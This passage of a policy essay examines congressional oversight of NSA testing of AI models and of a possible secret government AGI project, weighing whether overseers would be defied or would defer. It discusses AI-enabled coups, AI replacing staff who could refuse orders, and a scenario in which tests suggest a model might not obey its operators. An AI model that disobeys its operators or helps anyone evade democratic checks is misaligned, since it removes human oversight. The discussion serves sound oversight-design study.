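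Congress has stronger powers, but Trump's order relies on existing funds, so the testing could begin without a vote in Congress to fund it. Responsibility for AI is also spread among several committees, and in 2026 the members asking the most questions were in the minority. On June 8, Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), had to urge its chairman to call Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to a hearing. Democrats will have more power to call hearings in January, when they take control of both chambers.

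### What the senators asked for

| Date in 2026 | Senators | Request |
|---|---|---|
| June 8 | Warren | A hearing with administration officials on AI policy |
| August 4 | Gillibrand, Warner and three other Democrats | Standards and legal powers for restricting models |
| September 28 | Warren and Blumenthal | An explanation of the secret, voluntary tests |
| Early October | Warren and Blumenthal | Drafts, contacts with companies, what the tests measure and what follows if a model fails |
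| November 17 | Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds | A national effort to find and fix software flaws with AI |

Warner seems to have approved of the order's general idea but not of how it works in practice, so the dispute is not simply between supporters and opponents of the NSA. On June 2 he called the order a "rehash" of earlier proposals, including some that his own committee had passed in each of the last three years (Senator Warner's office's *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026)). By August he was objecting to how the administration used its power. Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) criticizes the administration's "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

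Warren and Blumenthal's October letter was the most specific. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described it as part of a sustained push for answers. Besides the items in the table, the senators asked for a 31-question survey that the administration had reportedly sent to companies, and for the companies' replies. They also asked whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups or academics, and set a deadline of October 19. Answers to their questions about the tests would help an overseer judge the NSA's work, but their questions about lobbying mainly concern whether the companies had too much influence over the White House.

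The one bipartisan request came from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), and Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They wrote to Clayton that AI was finding software flaws faster than organizations could repair them, and urged his task force to launch a "national cyber defense grand challenge". They wanted milestones, a plan that gave each agency a task, and independent methods from NIST for measuring whether the defenses worked. They did not ask which models the NSA had tested or whether it had held any back, and they did not request a briefing on either subject.

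Their concern about cyberattacks was reasonable, and legislators can improve an agency's work by giving it useful goals. Rounds may also have asked harder questions in classified meetings. In public, though, the two senators treated the task force as a partner that needed a bigger mission, and the requests for facts about model testing came from Democrats who could not compel an answer. This does not show that the majority acquiesced, because outsiders don't know what its members had been told. But in mid-November, when at least one company had reportedly been holding back research for weeks at the NSA's request, a senator who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to the intelligence director about AI without mentioning encryption.

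## Whether an AGI program is more at risk from defiance or from deference

In 2026 the NSA was testing AI models that companies had built. If the government built its own, the officials running the project would also be the main source of information about it. People who have proposed such a project have written far more about speed and espionage than about who would supervise it.

### Proposals for a government project

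In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI program modeled on the secret Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the program's aim as "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which leaves little room for an overseer who wants to slow down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a similar project that June in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort, perhaps working for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected Congress to be involved, partly because the project would need trillions of dollars, and suggested in a footnote that the Senate should confirm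 its key officials. He pointed out that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, though the War Department did tell a few congressional leaders in 1944 so that they would get its budget through without questions. Those briefings were much like the ones the Gang of Eight gets now.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews by the consultancy Gladstone AI with more than 100 specialists about how such a project could work. It deals mostly with espionage, hardware and the difficulty of controlling the AI. On oversight, Harris and Harris warn that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this". They want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) unchecked. The nuclear chain of command stops a rogue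 officer from launching a missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A copy of it would therefore restrain the project's staff much better than the president.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run an AGI project, but has the most detailed plan for supervising one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or refuse new training runs and wider permissions for the AI systems. The project would also have its own auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a channel for staff to dissent. Someone would have to resolve each complaint, and a representative could speak for the person who made it, to keep them anonymous. But only the board, selected executive branch officials, the auditors and the risk team would hear about a dangerous new capability, so Congress would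 depend on the board for that news.

Another option is to avoid most of the secrecy. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the model of the Apollo moon program, which was public and run by civilians. They argue that secret, centralized development would concentrate power "in the hands of the few". Openness would solve much of the oversight problem, but Harris and Harris believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company already. Both concerns are reasonable, and they conflict only in part. A project could publish its budget, its rules and many of its safety results while protecting the model and the methods behind it.

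### The argument for defiance

Defiance begins as evasion, but if the project succeeds, the people running it may become powerful enough to ignore an order openly. The argument has four premises:

1. Officials would divide the project into compartments, so hardly anyone inside would see all of it and very few people outside would see any.
2. Secret programs usually change course because someone inside refuses to go along or tells an outsider.
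3. AI would take over much of the work, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse or leak.
4. A capable enough system would let whoever controlled it disregard Congress and the courts.

The first premise is nearly certain. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and restrictions on leaving. A team of a few hundred would also be smaller than the group the NSA had cleared within nine months for its warrantless surveillance program.

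The record mostly supports the view that the overseers acquiesced. Jack Goldsmith and James Comey forced a change to the warrantless surveillance program from inside the Justice Department, and Edward Snowden exposed the bulk collection of phone records. But hundreds of people knew about the warrantless program for years before the public did, so insiders are a slow check even when there are many of them.

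The third premise is the main new element. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could replace many of them. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks the heads of AI companies might be able to overthrow the government without their employees' help, because AI would be doing most of the employees' work.

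Aschenbrenner sees this as a reason to put the government in charge. He trusts the checks that have restrained the state for centuries, including "generals refusing to follow illegal orders". But that check also depends on people being able to refuse. If AI can replace a company's engineers, it can presumably replace many of the people who carry out a general's orders, so the danger he sees in private companies would also exist in a government that controlled the technology.

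Some evidence suggests that the work is shifting to AI. Insiders told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that AI already wrote as much as half of their company's code, and they expected it to write 75 percent by the end of the year. But people still decided what the code was for, and those decisions matter most to an overseer.

An automated project might be easier to audit than one staffed by people. Software can record every instruction it receives, whereas the only record of some CIA briefings was a one-paragraph memo. Developers can also try to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. But the project would control the records and the training unless a law gave someone else access to them.

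The fourth premise has the least evidence, because no existing system gives its owner that kind of power. But it may not need to be literally true, because officials don't need superintelligence to ignore an overseer's order if they are confident that nobody will enforce it.

### The argument for deference

The argument for deference assumes that overseers hear something close to the truth and let the project go ahead anyway. It also has four premises:

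1. Only a few legislators, and perhaps a judge or two, would have clearance.
2. Only the project's own staff would understand the system well enough to say what it could do.
3. Competition with China would make it costly to object.
4. Overseers in that position tend to accept what they hear.

The first premise follows from decades of practice, but by itself it shows only that the overseers would be weak, not that they would defer.

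The second premise is stronger for AI than it was for surveillance. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, calls the problem a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name, because secrecy hides what the agencies do and the AI they use is hard to interpret. Each problem makes the other worse, since most of the experts who could examine the system have no clearance, and most of the legislators with clearance could not understand it.

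In 2009 the NSA told the FISA court that no single person fully understood its phone records system. Engineers could eventually work out what the system was doing and fix it, but the developers of a frontier model may not be able to do the same. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model's new abilities can surprise even its developers, and that the science of testing for dangerous abilities is still immature.

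Acquiescence is harder to identify when overseers receive an accurate account that nobody can interpret, because they have not been adequately informed. It would be fairer to criticize them for not demanding better tests, or staff who could understand the results.

Aschenbrenner gives a good example of the pressure from China. Some tests suggest that the next system might not obey its operators, and someone proposes delaying it for three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current system and is racing ahead. He uses the example to show how hard the project's own decisions would be, but a senator on the intelligence committee would be in an even worse position. If she supported the delay and China won, voters would know to blame her. She might also depend on the same agencies for evidence both that the system was safe and that there was no time to check.

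However, voters care about AI, which gives politicians a reason to object that they rarely had with surveillance. After Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote to the candidates for majority leader, asking them to show how they would deliver on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Amy Zegart's finding that oversight wins few votes may therefore not apply to AI. But these voters were mostly thinking about private companies. They might feel differently about a national project if the president told them it was a few months behind China's.

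### When the president directs the project and its overseers

A president could control both an AGI project and its overseers. He would appoint the head of the project, decide who got clearance, and could dismiss inspectors general. The leaders of his party in Congress might remove a committee chair who displeased him. The Director of National Intelligence, who already leads the White House's AI task force, serves at the president's pleasure.

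A president might not need a new law to start an AGI project. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Defense Production Act lets him control the distribution of scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defense contracts. If he used it to take most of the advanced computing power, he could effectively stop private companies from training the largest models. She adds that people dispute how far he could go without Congress or the courts. If he could go that far, Congress would lose its best chance to set conditions, which is before the project begins.

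Safeguards that depend on the president are also easy to undo. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they planned to train very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How long past programs stayed hidden

If an AGI project stayed hidden for as long as the big surveillance programs did, its overseers might learn of it too late. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a forecast that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. If that growth were spread evenly over the seven years, computing power would increase about 3.7 times a year, doubling roughly every six months. The table applies this rate to periods of secrecy from earlier cases.

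| What was hidden, and from whom | Period | Length | Growth in computing power over the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless surveillance, from the public | October 2001 to December 2005 | 50 months | About 250 times |
| Bulk phone records, from the public | May 2006 to June 2013 | 7 years | About 10,000 times |
| CIA interrogation techniques, from the full intelligence committees | August 2002 to September 2006 | 49 months | About 200 times |
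| The NSA's misuse of phone records, from the FISA court | August 2006 to January 2009 | 29 months | About 25 times |

This measure is crude because a model trained with 250 times the computing power is not 250 times as capable, and developers may not use everything the hardware allows. But better algorithms also improve models, and progress can be fast. OpenAI's o1 model scored 2 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Its successor o3, released a few months later, scored 25 percent.

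AI companies have their own rules about how often to test their models. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as computing power, doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Even counting only growth in computing power, a project that stayed hidden for 50 months would pass OpenAI's threshold about eight times in that period.

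Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the project would be underway by 2028 at the latest and would produce superintelligence by 2030. If it began in January 2027 and stayed secret for as long as the warrantless program did, the public would learn of it in March 2031, after it had succeeded. This is only one person's forecast, and slower progress would give overseers more time.

Formal oversight schedules are much better suited to this pace. The 180-day limit on restricted covert action briefings is about one doubling time at this rate, and the FISA court reviewed the phone records program every 90 days. But frequent reviews help little if they all rely on the same false description, as the court's did until 2009.

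### Where surveillance is a poor guide

The most obvious difference is that private companies build the leading models, so many people outside the government understand the technology. Some of them have been unusually open about its dangers. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) points out that industries do not usually warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe. The phone companies that helped the NSA after 2001 gave the public no warning.

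But that check would weaken if the companies became part of a national project, and it already has gaps. One researcher told Harris and Harris that AI companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, one of whom believed the reason was their concern for safety. If companies can silence their staff, the government could silence them more easily, because it can also prosecute people who reveal secrets.

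The harm from AI may also be impossible to reverse. When the NSA broke the FISA court's rules, a judge could stop the searches and order the agency to delete the data, which limited the damage but did not undo the intrusion. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of a system more capable than humans would be permanent and probably catastrophic. Congress has mostly investigated the agencies after a scandal, which would be too late if the first serious failure were irreversible. An AGI project would need approval before each major step. She proposes formal checkpoints at which its leaders would have to show that continuing was safe.

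The project's buildings, though, would be hard to hide. Harris and Harris think it may need a data center that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and Aschenbrenner expects one costing a trillion dollars. The government did hide the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, even though Chessen and Martell estimate that it cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, the equivalent of $100 billion today. But that was during a world war, before commercial satellites and before investors tracked large orders of computer chips. Congress could infer from a visible data center that a project probably existed, but not what the AI inside could do.

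Deference seems the more likely failure at first. Most of Congress would know that something was being built and would probably be funding it. A few members would attend secret briefings, where they would have little technical help and would hear about China's progress. Defiance is less likely while the project still needs money and people, but it could do more damage later. Early deference would also make later defiance easier. Overseers have the most leverage while the project depends on them, and if they don't insist on records, technical staff and the power to stop a training run during that period, they may never get them.

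### Matching safeguards to failures

After a scandal, the usual remedy is to require more reports to the intelligence committees, but a deferential committee would make little use of them.

Suppose a hypothetical project reports half of its serious problems. If its overseers understand 40 percent of the reported problems and act on 20 percent of those they understand, they correct only 4 percent of all the problems. A law that forces the project to report everything would raise that to 8 percent. Giving the overseers technical staff and a binding vote might help more. If they understood 80 percent of the reported problems and acted on 60 percent of those, they would correct 24 percent of the total, even with the project still reporting only half.

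The result would be different for a project that reported only 5 percent of its problems. Better overseers would then correct 2.4 percent of all its problems, while the weaker overseers would correct 8 percent if the project reported everything. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why it matters to know which failure is more likely.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it would do | Likely weakness |
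|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records outside the project's control | Evasion | Preserve test results and the instructions people gave the AI | Someone has to read them |
| Protected disclosure | Evasion | Let staff take concerns to cleared outsiders without losing their jobs | Automation leaves fewer staff to speak up |
| Penalties for false reports | Evasion | Make officials personally responsible for misleading overseers | Officials may admit fewer mistakes |
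| Opposing counsel | Deference | Give someone the job of arguing against the next step | The FISA court's outside advisers have had little visible effect |
| Cleared technical staff | Deference | Let overseers run or check the tests themselves | Many would probably come from the project or its contractors |
| Wider membership | Deference | Brief more legislators, with more varied interests | A higher risk of leaks |
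| Expiry dates | Deference | Stop the project unless Congress votes to continue | Members may fear blame for stopping it |
| Shared consent | Presidential direction | Require approval from people the president does not control | A president may dismiss them |

A law protecting whistleblowers would need clear language. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a 2013 defense law sets a standard of "substantial and specific danger" for whistleblowers. She suggests extending protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help an engineer who has seen an alarming test result but cannot yet prove what it means.

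She also looks to CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979 any official could write such a message, but only the NSA could transmit it. An AGI project should avoid having a single agency control transmission, because an agency with a stake in the project could then hold back a warning about it.

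An expiry date works only if something stops when it arrives. Section 702's expiry in June 2026 did not stop the surveillance. A law for an AGI project could instead end its funding and its permission to train new models on a fixed date, with no grace period. Members of Congress who feared losing to China would probably still vote to renew both, but they would have to do so openly, and could demand test results first.

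Shared consent is the hardest safeguard to build. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be a strong check on the project's managers, but a president might dismiss its members, as Trump did with the Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That board lost its quorum, but the surveillance it reviewed continued. Congress could keep an AGI project from continuing in the same way by barring new training runs while the board lacks a quorum. A president who dismissed the members would then halt the project, unless he was also willing to break that law.

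### The bills and committees proposed in late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to check companies' models.

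The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Its three sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office.

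These measures mostly address evasion by companies rather than by the government. But the SAFE AI Act also bears on the argument for defiance, because it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improved and require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". That would allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research, which would preserve some of the people who could refuse an order or report a problem. A government AGI project would need the same rule at least as much as a company would.

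The bills would do much less about presidential direction. They would let a department block a model, but the president can fire that department's secretary. Government evaluators could also come under the same pressure as the civilian testers who were reportedly told to report to a White House office.

Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders under it almost immediately. At the forecast growth rate, the computing power available for training would increase about sevenfold in those 18 months. The administration has moved faster on one point, giving companies until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, but a president can withdraw such a deadline as easily as he set it.

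Some proposals would better address the problem of deference by changing Congress itself. In 1995 Congress lost its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members independent advice on science. Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding that expertise in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland also wants to rebuild it, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). A revived office could help members question an agency's claims about a model, as long as its experts could see the classified tests. Congress's existing auditors have often lacked that access.

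Van Hollen also proposed a bipartisan joint committee on AI to write legislation and study AI's risks. He was answering a letter from Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had suggested a select committee of the Senate alone. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued for a joint select committee to deal with automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Baird's alternative is a temporary commission of officials and outside experts, like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. The commission could design an oversight system fairly quickly, but other people would have to run that system.

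A joint committee could bring in legislators who have no long relationship with the intelligence agencies. But if it also designed an AGI project, it would have the same conflict of interest as the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Hickenlooper told his colleagues that a select committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. That gives its members a good reason to question a Republican president's project, but perhaps less reason to question a Democrat's. Members and their staff would also need clearance, or they would have to rely on the intelligence committees for facts.
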